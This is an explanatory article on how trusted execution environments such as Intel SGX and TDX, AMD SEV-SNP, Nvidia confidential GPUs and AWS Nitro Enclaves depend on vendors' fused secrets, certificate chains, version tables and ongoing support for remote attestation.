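# How trusted execution depends on hardware vendors' keys and continued support

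## What a trusted execution environment is and why its maker must be trusted

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on it, whose memory and code the hardware shields from the machine's owner and operating system. People use TEEs to run programs on somebody else's computers, most often a cloud company's, without having to trust the owner. Encryption has long protected data in storage and data crossing a network, but while a program is using data, the data is normally in memory in readable form, and whoever administers the machine can copy it. TEEs are meant to protect data while it is in use, and the industry sells this protection as confidential computing.

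The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. A TEE gives "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot read or change the data inside it, or change the code. Outsiders include the operator, who runs the machine and can reach it physically. The stated goal is to make an attack by the operator no longer worth its cost, which is less than a guarantee.

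A remote customer cannot see whether these protections are in place, since a dishonest operator could send identical messages from an ordinary machine. The customer relies instead on a statement signed by the chip, and believes it because the vendor that designed the chip vouches for its signing key. The customer's protection against the operator also depends on the vendor to sign the firmware and publish which versions are safe.

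### A secret sent to a rented server

Suppose a clinic rents a virtual machine to run a program that searches its patient records for dangerous drug combinations. The encrypted records are already on the server. The clinic has to send the program the decryption key without letting the server's operator get it. The steps below follow AMD's design as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe it in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They note that other makers' designs differ mostly in naming and firmware interface details.

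The first protection is isolation. A cloud server runs a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read and write everything its virtual machines hold. AMD designed its TEE assuming that the hypervisor is hostile. The hypervisor still controls when the clinic's virtual machine runs, but it can no longer read that machine's memory or registers. It also still controls which physical memory each of the machine's addresses points to, so it could try to replace a current page with an old copy. The processor guards against this by checking memory accesses against a table of page ownership, and a swapped page triggers a fault that the clinic's machine can catch.

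An engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns, using a different key for each virtual machine. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates each key at random and never releases it in readable form.

The clinic also needs to know that the right program is running. As the virtual machine starts, the secure processor computes a measurement, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software loaded into it. It works page by page:

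new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384 of the page's contents, the page's address, its type, its access permissions)

Each step takes in the result of the step before, so changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value. The clinic has to work out the expected value beforehand from its own build of the software, and even a timestamp left in a file will prevent a match. A measurement only identifies a program, so buggy software still has a valid one. The measurement does not cover anything loaded after start-up unless the measured software checks it.

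Remote attestation carries the measurement to the clinic:

1. The clinic sends a random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.
2. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and hashes the public one together with the clinic's number.
3. The secure processor puts that hash into an attestation report, along with the measurement, the firmware versions and the chip's identity. It signs the report with the device key, a signing key tied to that one chip.
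4. The clinic, acting as the verifier, checks that a chain of certificates leads from the device key up to the vendor root key, the vendor's top signing key. It then compares the contents of the report with what it expects.
5. If everything matches, the clinic encrypts its secret to the program's public key and sends it.

The operator relays all of these messages but cannot open the last one. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the program's image is readable before it starts, so an attacker could read any secret included in it. The secret must therefore arrive after the program starts, and only once the checks have passed.

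When the program later saves its results to disk, it can seal them, which means encrypting them under a key that the hardware ties to that chip. No other machine can decrypt the file, so the data is lost if the chip fails. ANSSI expects cloud customers to prefer a storage key that an outside service provides after a successful attestation, because sealed data cannot move with a virtual machine to another host.

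The clinic cannot check the vendor the way it checks the program. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards community's general architecture for attestation. It describes systems built in layers, each of which measures the next before starting it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so claims about it typically come from an outside "endorser", here the vendor. The RFC also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives the clinic evidence about its program, but for the chip underneath, the clinic relies on the vendor's word and whatever outside researchers have found.

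### The main systems

According to Asokan's timeline in *Hardware-assisted Trusted Execution Environments*, Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) arrived with the Skylake processors in 2015. It protects an enclave, which is a single program or part of one. The programmer splits the application into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part that talks to the operating system. Splitting the application takes work but leaves little code to review.

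Intel introduced TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) in May 2021. It protects a confidential virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it unchanged. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), TDX uses SGX enclaves internally for its attestation, so it depends on the older system. TDX reports also contain five measurement registers, while SGX and AMD's system report a single measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026) adds that four of the five can change while the machine runs.

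The system in the clinic's example is AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). AMD's earlier SEV generations encrypted whole virtual machines, and SNP added the page-ownership check that stops a hypervisor from remapping or replaying memory.

Nvidia's confidential GPUs extend the protection to the chips that run most AI models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidential mode became generally available on the H100 in June 2024. It also reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and hardly slows a 70-billion-parameter one. A client that uses such a GPU alongside a confidential virtual machine must trust both Nvidia and the processor's maker.

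AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated environments that Amazon's cloud division offers on its own servers. AWS is both the vendor and the operator, which are normally different companies in the other systems. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* places the root of trust in the company's Nitro system. The Nitro hypervisor produces the attestation documents, and AWS's own certificate authority signs them under a root certificate that lasts 30 years. AWS's key service can also act as the verifier, and *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* describes how the service checks the document and returns data encrypted to the enclave's public key. This arrangement could do a good deal to protect a clinic from its own administrators, but a clinic worried about AWS would still have to rely on AWS's own assurances.

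Arm has a comparable design, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, found no production hardware for it and had to test on an emulator.

### What the clinic takes on trust

When the clinic sends its key to the AMD server, it accepts five things from the vendor:

1. The chip's design isolates memory in the way the documentation describes, and contains no back door.
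2. The secret placed in the chip has stayed secret. The device key derives from it, and as Sakurai observes, the vendor knows either that key or the secret behind it.
3. Nobody has misused the vendor root key. Whoever controls it can certify any key as belonging to a genuine chip, including a key that lives in ordinary software.
4. The signed firmware and microcode (the low-level code that helps carry out a processor's instructions) are sound. The vendor can replace both after the sale, and so can change how the protection works.
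5. The status information is true and up to date. This is the material, also called collateral, that tells a verifier which certificates are valid and which firmware versions are safe. For Intel's chips, *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) lists certificates, revocation lists and version data, all from Intel's own provisioning service.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for the protection to hold. It includes the clinic's own program, and ANSSI warns that cloud providers often add their own start-up firmware to a customer's confidential virtual machine, some of it closed to review.

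There is little evidence that the vendor has done its part. The Confidential Computing Consortium does not require confidential computing to withstand attacks on the processor during manufacture or attacks when keys are generated or injected. It therefore largely assumes the first two items on the list. ANSSI likewise notes that the designs' stated protection does not cover manufacturers, or states able to coerce them. The agency added in October 2025 that none of the AMD, Arm or Intel platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Beyond the vendor's documentation, customers have mainly the work of researchers who look for vulnerabilities in the chips.

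### How the trust can fail

Security engineers sort failures into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the clinic's case, confidentiality fails if someone reads the records. Integrity fails if someone alters the program or its results, or forges the attestation report. A forged report soon leads to a loss of confidentiality too, because the clinic will send its key to an impostor, and encrypting the channel doesn't help when the impostor is the recipient.

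TEEs do not guarantee availability. The operator can switch the server off, and Asad and colleagues tell customers to buy redundancy elsewhere if they need it. Customers can also lose service if the vendor stops issuing certificates or security updates, because the server may keep running while a careful verifier refuses to send it anything.

A single point of failure here is anything whose failure alone voids the protection. Hartnell and Battaglia (2024), in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, point out that a lone TEE concentrates trust in one piece of hardware and its manufacturer. Spreading control over many parties instead means an attacker has to compromise several of them. Each of the five items above can be a single point of failure, but the number of machines affected varies enormously.

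At the smallest scale, a single chip fails, typically because someone has extracted its device key. The vendor can revoke that chip's certificate once it learns of the theft. Until then, an attacker can use the key to forge reports and deceive any client that accepts every genuine chip without checking which one it is dealing with. Sakurai builds a threat model on this case, in which an attacker opens up their own machine and passes it off as a server in a guarded data centre.

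When a generation of processors shares a flaw in its circuits, firmware or microcode, the whole generation fails, and replacing a server with another of the same model does not help. The vendor has to ship a fix and raise the security version number, a counter in the attestation report that lets verifiers tell patched machines from unpatched ones. This process, called TCB recovery, works only if some component beneath the flaw can still be trusted to install the update and prove that it was installed. A defect in the silicon itself may be impossible to fix with an update.

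The vendor can also fail. A thief might copy its root key, a government might compel it to sign something, or it might end support or go out of business. Even chips with no defects then lose some or all of their value as evidence, possibly across several generations at once, and the clinic can only switch vendors.

### The vendors' case

There is a serious argument for accepting this reliance on the maker. Anybody who runs a program on a processor already trusts its maker, since a back door in the chip would defeat any software running on it. A TEE still requires that trust but removes the need to trust several other parties. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists these as operating system and driver vendors, makers of platforms and peripherals, and service providers and their administrators. Asad and colleagues concede that a customer "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust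 in one". They consider it a good trade because the assumptions are public and a failure at AMD would be one well-defined event, whereas any of many people might misbehave in an ordinary cloud.

This comparison with an ordinary rented server is right, but it understates how much the clinic depends on the vendor. The owner of an ordinary processor depends mostly on how well the maker designed it. If burglars copied the maker's signing keys, programs already running on that processor would carry on much as before, but the clinic's attestation would no longer prove anything. For as long as the clinic uses the server, it needs the vendor to keep certain secrets and publish honest status information.

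Users must also still trust the operator to some extent. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium still counted basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, among those a TEE should resist. By 2026 Asad and colleagues placed memory-bus attacks outside AMD's threat model and assumed that whoever houses the machine would not mount them. Asokan had concluded in 2019 that "unconditional trust in hardware-TEEs is no longer acceptable", but still thought them useful as one defence among several. ANSSI similarly advises cloud customers to turn on confidential virtual machines where they are available, because they make many attacks harder, but to use a trusted provider or physically secured dedicated hardware if the operator itself might be the attacker.

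## How chip makers create, derive and certify device keys

When the clinic checked its attestation report, it followed certificates from the server's device key up to the vendor root key. At the factory, the vendor writes a random number into the chip's fuses, tiny circuit elements that a pulse of current sets permanently. The chip computes its keys, including the device key, from this number, and the vendor issues certificates for the matching public keys.

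To issue a certificate, the vendor has to learn the public half of the key pair. The chip could generate the pair and export only the public half, or the vendor could keep a copy of the factory secret and compute the public half itself. Intel said in 2015 that it kept copies, and AMD seems to as well, judging by how its certificate service works. If a vendor does keep copies, someone with access to its records could obtain a device key without touching the chip.

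### Intel's fused secrets

Each processor that supports SGX contains two root secrets, which differ from chip to chip. Attestation depends on the root provisioning key, and sealing stored data depends on the root sealing key.

In slides on the design of SGX, Intel (2015) stated that it generates a unique key for each processor, fuses it in during manufacturing and "maintains a database of these keys". The slides show that Intel's provisioning service used the database to check new machines. A machine had to prove that it held a key Intel had put in a real processor before the service would certify a signing key for it. The fused key is a random number with no public half, so Intel could check the proof only if it had the key or something computed from it.

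The slides do not name the key in the database, but heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, a 2024 news report that draws on older SGX documentation, identifies it as the root provisioning key. Intel stores it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys, inside a protected data centre.

Intel treats the root sealing key differently. In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says that it generates this key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. Intel was replying to a customer who could not see how to validate that the key stays private from Intel itself. The article offers no way to validate this, so the customer has to trust Intel.

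How Intel handles the root provisioning key today is less certain because, according to heise online, it no longer publishes documentation on that key. Intel's certificate service offers some indirect evidence that the company still has it. Customers can retrieve a separate certificate for every security level of a machine's processor family, and Intel adds new levels whenever it fixes a flaw, often years after the chip left the factory. Without the root key, Intel would find it hard to certify a chip's key for a level that did not exist when the chip was made.

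An attacker who reads the fuses gets only encrypted values. Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that a 128-bit "global wrapping key" built into the processor's circuitry encrypts both root secrets. Intel has not documented this key, but the academic researchers Victor Costan, Ilia Lebedev and Srinivas Devadas worked out its existence from Intel's patents. The key is the same in every chip produced from one lithography mask, the template that prints the circuit on the silicon, so thousands or millions of processors may share it.

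The wrapping key matters because nobody can change a fused secret. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had read both root keys from a discontinued low-cost Intel processor. Lauverjat, whose company sold SGX products, points out that Ermolov had the keys in encrypted form and could not use them, but concedes that those processors are permanently less safe, since anybody who later obtained the wrapping key could use the copied values.

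### How an Intel machine signs a report

Programs never receive the root secrets. An enclave that needs a key requests one from the processor, which computes it from the root secrets, the enclave's identity, the type of key and a value that the machine's owner can set. Different enclaves therefore get different keys, and the processor can reserve some keys for enclaves that Intel wrote.

On Intel's machines the device key is the provisioning certification key, or PCK. Intel describes it as unique to the processor (or to the server, if several processors share one identity), to the security version of the hardware and to the version of the small Intel enclave that uses it. The PCK does not sign customers' reports directly. If the clinic ran its program in an SGX enclave, the signatures would build up like this:

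1. The processor writes a report on the clinic's enclave and authenticates it with a symmetric key. Only the enclave that will receive the report, on the same processor, can obtain that key.
2. Intel's quoting enclave receives the report, checks it and signs it with an attestation key. The signed version is what Intel calls a quote, and it can go to a verifier anywhere.
3. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, uses the PCK to sign a statement that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave.
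4. Intel has already signed a certificate for the PCK through one of its intermediate certificate authorities, which draws its own authority from Intel's SGX root key.

The clinic checks these signatures in the opposite order. It starts with Intel's root certificate, which it must already have, and works down to its own program's measurement. TDX's confidential virtual machines rely on the same chain.

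The quoting enclave creates the attestation key on the machine. Danko, a user of Intel's support forum, asked where this key comes from and cited an Intel paper that derives it from the enclave's sealing key. Intel replied that sealing keys derive from the root sealing key. If Intel does erase its copy of the root sealing key, it cannot compute the attestation keys of its customers' machines.

Someone who has a machine's PCK can forge a quote without the machine's real attestation key. They can generate a new attestation key in ordinary software and use the PCK to sign a statement that it belongs to a quoting enclave, and the clinic will see a valid chain. Anyone who has the root provisioning key and knows Intel's derivation method can compute the PCK, so erasing the root sealing key does not prevent forged quotes, though it does help protect data that customers have sealed to the chip.

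### Servers with more than one processor

Large servers often have two or more processors, and an enclave may run on any of them, so the processors need a common identity. According to enclaive, each processor starts with its own keys, a registration service confirms that each processor is authentic, and the processors then negotiate shared keys over a secure connection. Intel calls these shared keys platform root keys.

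These platform root keys did not exist at the factory, so Intel has to get them from the server before it can issue a certificate. The operator sends them to Intel in a "platform manifest", using one of two services. If the operator registers directly, Intel stores the root keys and later uses them to compute the public halves of the server's PCKs. With indirect registration, Intel says it discards the root keys immediately after deriving the PCK and will never store them for that server.

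The clinic can tell which method its operator used from the CachedKeys field in each PCK certificate. The field is "true" if Intel stored the keys and "false" if it did not. This is the clearest current documentation of any secret that Intel keeps. A hospital group worried about a breach at Intel could insist on certificates marked "false", but it would still have to trust that Intel deleted the keys, which Intel held at least briefly. An operator who registers indirectly presumably also has to resend the manifest to get certificates for newer firmware.

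For both registration services, the public half offers little reassurance, because in ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography the public key is calculated from the private key. A company that derives the PCK's public half from a root secret will normally have computed the private half first.

### EPID and DCAP

Intel's first attestation scheme for SGX, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures to hide which machine had signed a quote. Each processor joined a large group and had its own private key, but a single public key verified all of the group's signatures. A verifier learned only that some genuine processor in the group had signed the quote. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, from December 2018, says that Intel chose this approach to protect users' privacy, which made sense for SGX on personal computers.

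According to Intel's slides, EPID had three kinds of key: a master issuing key for admitting members, a public key for the group and a private key for each member. Each machine generated its own member key, which Intel did not need to know. Intel still decided who could join by checking for a provisioning secret fused into the chip. An impostor with a copy of that secret could have enrolled as the real chip and received a valid membership.

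EPID also required verifiers to send each quote to a web service that Intel operated, which reported whether a member of a valid group had signed it. Production use required a commercial licence. Intel scheduled the service to close on 2 April 2025 and now lists only one type of remote attestation for SGX.

That remaining type uses ECDSA signatures, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, and comes with software called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). The four steps above describe this type. The operator or the clinic downloads the certificates from Intel in advance, so it can check quotes without contacting Intel each time. Intel says it made the change because some organisations did not want to outsource decisions about trust, a single point of verification did not suit peer-to-peer networks, and some customers had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy, such as needing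 to know which machine they were dealing with.

Intel dropped EPID from its mainstream server line with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, saying that data-centre customers preferred ECDSA because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. This is true in daily operation. A DCAP verifier with recent certificates could keep working if Intel's website went down for an afternoon, while an EPID verifier would have had to wait. But a DCAP verifier depends no less on Intel's secrets, because Intel still writes the provisioning secret into the chip and signs the certificate used to authenticate the chip's key.

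### Why AMD gave each firmware version its own key

AMD's early SEV processors signed their reports with a chip endorsement key (CEK), which stayed the same for the life of the chip. The running firmware version appeared only in a data field of the report. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how an operator could install an old firmware version with a known flaw, use the flaw to run code on AMD's secure processor and copy the CEK. The operator could then sign reports that listed any firmware version, including those AMD had released to fix the flaw. Updating the firmware could not help because the stolen key remained valid.

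AMD introduced the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK) with SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines it as a signing key that the chip derives from its unique secrets and the security version numbers of its firmware. When AMD fixes a flaw and raises a version number, the chip gets a new device key, and AMD issues a new certificate that lists the new version.

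The difficulty is to let the chip have a new key for every version without letting old, flawed firmware compute the keys of its successors. AMD uses a chain of hashes, which works because a hash function H is practically impossible to run backwards. The root seed in the fuses is S₂₅₅, and each lower seed is the hash of the one above it:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

At start-up, code fixed permanently in the chip (the boot ROM) reads the root seed. For firmware version v, it applies the hash function H 255 − v times and passes the result, Sᵥ, to the firmware. It then erases the higher seeds and closes a hardware latch that blocks all reads of the fuses until the machine next loses power. The firmware can hash Sᵥ again to get older seeds, but it would have to reverse H to get a newer one.

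### A worked example with six versions

Suppose the version numbers ran only from 0 to 5. AMD would pick S₅ at random, fuse it into the chip, and the rest would follow:

- S₄ = H(S₅)
- S₃ = H(S₄)
- S₂ = H(S₃)
- S₁ = H(S₂)
- S₀ = H(S₁)

The clinic's server arrives with firmware version 2. Each time it starts, the boot ROM hashes S₅ three times and passes the result, S₂, to the firmware, which derives its device key from it. AMD's certificate identifies this key as belonging to this chip at version 2.

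Then an attacker finds a flaw in version 2 and copies S₂. The attacker can use it to forge reports for version 2, and can hash it once or twice more to forge reports for versions 1 and 0. AMD then releases version 3, for which the boot ROM hashes the root seed only twice and passes on S₃. To forge reports for version 3, the attacker would have to work backwards from S₂ to the input that produced it, and nobody has a practical way to do that. If the clinic accepts only reports from version 3 or later, it is safe again on the same chip.

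If the attacker copies S₅ instead, they can work down the whole chain just as the boot ROM does. When AMD releases version 4, the attacker hashes S₅ once to get the new seed. The certificate AMD issues for version 4 matches the attacker's key, because the real chip computes the same key.

| Seed the attacker copies | Versions the attacker can forge | Lowest version that is still safe |
|---|---|---|
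| S₀ | 0 | 1 |
| S₂ | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| S₄ | 0 to 4 | 5 |
| S₅, the root seed | 0 to 5 | None |

If a chip's root seed leaks, no update can help, because the seed is stored in fuses and can't be changed. AMD could revoke the chip's certificates, or the clinic could refuse to deal with that chip. Each chip has its own seed, so a leak affects only that chip. Shen and Qin used only software to extract root seeds from AMD's Milan generation of server processors.

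Firmware with version number 255 would be at the top of the real chain and receive the root seed itself, with no hashing to protect it. AMD's actual version numbers start low, so the released firmware is many hashes away from the root seed. But anyone who can get a chip to accept firmware numbered 255 can read out its root seed, including AMD, which signs the firmware.

### What the real chip does differently

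The example treats the firmware as one program, but Shen and Qin found four layers on Milan chips: the boot ROM, a boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. The last three each have a version number from 0 to 255. Each layer runs a hash chain for the layer above it, and the seed a layer receives becomes the top of the next chain. The final key therefore depends on every version number.

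The hand-over between layers is also slightly different from the simplified formula. If the next layer has version v, it receives two values:

- its own seed, H(zeros followed by Sᵥ)
- Sᵥ₋₁, from which it can compute the seeds of older versions

The zeros ensure that a layer's own seed never equals a link in the chain. The results in the table stay the same, because a layer can still compute its own seed and all older ones but no newer ones.

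A fix therefore has to raise the right version number. An attacker who steals the boot loader's seed has the top of the chain for the SEV firmware and can compute that firmware's seed at any version. AMD would have to raise the boot loader's version number, because raising the SEV firmware's or the microcode's would not stop the attacker.

AMD made old seeds computable so that, after an update to version 3, a program can still read data it encrypted under a key tied to version 2 and encrypt it again. Under AMD's specification, the operator can install new firmware and have the chip keep signing reports with the previous version's key until customers have fetched the new certificates. The operator can also install firmware provisionally and roll it back, and the chip will not sign with the new version's key until the operator commits to that version.

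### Whether AMD keeps the seeds

AMD's certificates come from its Key Distribution System, a set of hardware security modules with a public web interface. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a customer sends the chip's identifier and a set of version numbers, and the system returns a certificate for the key that the chip would have at those versions. The system generates each certificate on request and does not store it.

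The system must therefore be able to compute the public half of a chip's key at short notice. AMD probably keeps one 32-byte seed for each chip, or something close to it, and derives the keys as it needs them. It could in principle have recorded the public keys at the factory and discarded the seeds, but that would have meant storing a very large number of keys. On Milan and Genoa chips, a request can contain three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, so each chip has 128 × 128 × 128 × 256, or about 537 million, possible keys.

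According to the document, customers may also request certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so that they can update as soon as it arrives. Elsewhere it lists an error for version numbers above the latest release, so it is unclear how far ahead customers can request certificates in practice. Either way, AMD can certify a key before the chip has computed it.

This is an inference, though a strong one, and it agrees with Sakurai's observation that the vendor knows either the device key or the secret it is derived from. It also suggests that both companies retain secrets they could in theory have deleted so that they can compute a chip's future keys. They can then fix a flaw, change every affected chip's key and have new certificates ready without enrolling the chips again. If a chip generated its own keys, the vendor would not know them, but after each fix the chip would have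 to prove that it was genuine before the vendor could certify its new key.

### The cloud provider's key

A cloud provider can use a different signing key, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), on its AMD servers. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) says that AMD holds a 256-bit VLEK seed for each combination of cloud provider and processor product. The key does not come from the chip's fuses, and its certificate names the provider where a VCEK certificate would name the chip.

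AMD describes how the key gets to a server:

1. The provider asks AMD for a VLEK for a particular chip and firmware version.
2. AMD hashes the provider's seed down to that version, using the same kind of chain as for the VCEK.
3. AMD encrypts the result with a transport key that derives from a secret unique to that chip.
4. The provider loads the encrypted value into the chip, which decrypts it and can then sign reports with the VLEK.

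The third step is further evidence that AMD keeps chip secrets, or at least keys derived from them, since its Key Distribution System needs the transport key to encrypt the value. The provider passes the encrypted value along but should not be able to read it.

Unlike a VCEK certificate, a VLEK certificate identifies to the clinic the company that enrolled the key. But all of a provider's machines with the same product and firmware version sign with the same VLEK, so an attacker who extracts it from one of them can pose as any of the others. Shen and Qin note that the VLEK inherits its security from the chip's own key, which protects the VLEK during delivery to the chip. An attacker who has extracted the root seed of a server that uses a VLEK can probably also decrypt the VLEK that AMD sent to it.

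The operator can require a virtual machine to use only the VLEK, so the customer may not get to choose the key. A separate setting makes the chip return reports with zeros in place of a signature, and a verifier will reject these reports.

### AMD's certificates

The AMD root key (ARK) signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for each device's VCEK. VLEKs have their own intermediate key under the same root. AMD's root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, and each VCEK certificate is valid for seven.

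AMD has a separate root key for each product, such as Milan, Genoa and Turin, although the smaller Siena line shares Genoa's. Intel uses one SGX root key for all generations. Someone who stole only Milan's root key could not certify fake Genoa chips, whereas the theft of Intel's root key would affect every SGX and TDX machine. Separate keys offer less protection if AMD stores them together, because a thief who can reach one may be able to reach them all.

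### Nvidia and AWS

Nvidia gives each confidential GPU its own key pair at manufacture and signs a certificate that chains up to an Nvidia root. Data-centre devices generally are moving towards this arrangement. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has a device identity specification that allows any number of intermediate certificates between the owner's root key and the device. Because devices have little storage, the specification does not require them to supply the intermediate certificates, so the verifier has to get them another way. If the clinic adds an Nvidia GPU to its AMD server, it has two chains to check, and a forged device key in either could expose the patient records.

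On AWS's Nitro system, the clinic has no signature from a separate chip maker to compare with AWS's. Anyone who controlled AWS's single root key could produce a valid attestation document for an enclave that did not exist.

### The secrets side by side

The table lists the main secrets. "Machines affected" is the number of machines that an attacker could impersonate, or whose protection would weaken, if only that secret leaked.

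| Secret | Who creates it | Who can hold a copy | Machines affected | Can it be replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Intel, at the factory | The chip; Intel, by its own account in 2015 | One | No |
| Intel root sealing key | Intel, at the factory | The chip; Intel says it erases its copy | One (sealed data) | No |
| Intel global wrapping key | Intel, in the circuit design | Every chip from the same mask; presumably Intel | All chips from that mask, if the attacker also reads their fuses | Only in new silicon |
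| Intel platform root keys | The processors in one server | The server; Intel, unless the operator registers indirectly | One server | Probably, by negotiating new ones |
| Intel PCK | The chip, from its provisioning secret | The chip; anyone with that secret | One, at one security version | Yes, by raising the version |
| Intel attestation key (DCAP) | The quoting enclave | The machine only, if Intel erases the sealing key | One | Yes |
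| Intel SGX root key | Intel | Intel | All SGX and TDX machines | Only if every verifier accepts a new root |
| AMD CEK | The chip, from a fused seed | The chip; probably AMD | One | No |
| AMD VCEK root seed | AMD, at the factory | The chip; almost certainly AMD | One, at every version | No |
| AMD VCEK for one version | The chip, from the root seed | The chip; anyone with the root seed or a newer seed | One, at that version | Yes, by raising the version |
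| AMD VLEK seed | AMD | AMD; enrolled chips hold values derived from it | One provider's machines of one product | Probably, since it is not in fuses |
| AMD root key | AMD, one per product | AMD | All chips of that product | Doubtful on existing chips, because AMD ties its public half to each device |
| Nvidia device key | Nvidia, at the factory | The GPU; Nvidia, if its factory process keeps one | One GPU | Not if it is in fuses |
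| AWS Nitro root key | AWS | AWS | All Nitro enclaves under that root | Only if every verifier accepts a new root |

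## What a verifier needs from the vendor to check a machine

A valid certificate chain shows the clinic that a key belongs to a genuine chip, but not whether somebody has since stolen the key or whether the chip's firmware has a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. To check for these problems, the clinic needs current information from the vendor, and most of it expires within weeks.

Suppose the clinic moves its program to an Intel server and runs it in a TDX confidential virtual machine. Intel's guide for TDX operators, *Infrastructure Setup*, describes what each side has to obtain. The clinic can check the quote on any computer, even one with no Intel security features.

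### The quote and its certificates

The server's quoting enclave produces the quote without contacting Intel. The server does need a certificate for its device key, the PCK. The operator fetched this certificate from Intel earlier and keeps it in a local cache.

A sample PCK certificate in the documentation for Intel's certification service is valid for seven years, but in practice the operator has to replace it sooner because each certificate covers one set of firmware versions. After most firmware fixes, the operator must also register the server with Intel again. Otherwise, Intel's service has no certificate for the new versions and returns an error, so the server cannot prove that it has the fix.

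The clinic follows the certificate chain up to Intel's root certificate, which it should get directly from Intel, because an operator who supplied a false root could approve fake chips.

A separate branch leads from the same root to a TCB signing certificate. Intel uses the matching key to sign its version tables.

### Revocation lists and version tables

The clinic next needs three kinds of collateral. Revocation lists identify certificates that Intel has withdrawn. The version table, which Intel calls TCB Info, gives the status of each firmware version for one processor family. A third file identifies the genuine versions of the quoting enclave.

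Each item expires on the date in its "next update" field, which Intel currently sets at 30 days after download. The root revocation list may last longer, since a sample in the same guide is valid for a year. Intel requires production systems to cache collateral, and its terms of use forbid them to request it again for every check. The cache can belong to the operator or the clinic.

Without a version table, the clinic knows which firmware versions the server runs but not whether they are safe. A stale revocation list is more dangerous, because the check appears to succeed. After researchers forged quotes with a genuine key in the TEE.fail attack, Intel asked verifiers to replace any list fetched before 9 November 2025, since the forgeries would still pass a check against an old list.

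### Comparing the versions

The clinic reads the processor family from the PCK certificate and finds the matching version table, which lists levels from newest to oldest. Each level has 16 component version numbers, plus one for the provisioning certification enclave, which vouches for the quoting enclave. The server matches a level only if each of the server's numbers is at least as high as the corresponding number for that level. The clinic takes the status of the first level that matches.

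The sample table in Intel's documentation has two levels. They differ only in the enclave's version, which is 11 for the newer level and 5 for the older. Both require version 1 of the early microcode update. If a server meets the other 15 requirements, the results are:

| Early microcode version | Enclave version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Up to date |
| 1 | 8 | Out of date |
| 1 | 4 | Not supported |
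| 0 | 11 | Not supported |

The last server fails because one component is too old for either level. For TDX, the clinic also compares version numbers in the quote itself, including the version of the TDX module, which is the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines.

### Applying a policy

The result is a status, and the clinic has to decide which statuses to accept. A fully patched server may still get "ConfigurationNeeded", for example because the operator has left hyper-threading on, which lets two programs share a processor core. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the program itself must contain a defence. Intel notes that its collateral cannot show whether the program does, but the clinic can check its own source code, which the measurement ties to the quote.

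The clinic then checks its random number and the measurement, as it did for the AMD server. If the result meets its policy, the clinic releases the decryption key.

### TCB recovery and grace periods

In each TCB recovery, Intel issues a fix along with new certificates and version tables. Intel aims to do this twice a year. Operators then have to install the fix, often restart their servers, and collect the new certificates.

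After Intel discloses a flaw, it allows a grace period during which machines without the fix can still pass. If it marked them all as out of date on the day of disclosure, careful verifiers would immediately reject much of the world's supply of trusted execution machines. However, attackers can read about the flaw during the grace period.

Under the old EPID scheme, Intel checked the quotes itself, so its grace period applied to everybody. According to Intel, some software companies wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none, but the service could not apply several policies. Intel could also change the date when enforcement began. In 2022 Sahira_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum, posted *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, which said that Intel now aimed to enforce its 2022.1 update in production by 18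 April 2023 instead of from 19 July 2022. Intel cited feedback from partners and functional problems on some products, and added that the fixes still worked. During those nine months, a verifier that wanted to reject unpatched machines could not have relied on Intel's status to identify them.

With DCAP, the clinic can set its own grace period, but it has to know which table it is using. Intel offers an "early" table, usually on the day it discloses a flaw, and a "standard" table, which now follows 12 months later. A verifier that does not specify gets the standard one. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates:

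| TCB recovery | Disclosure and early table | Same table becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
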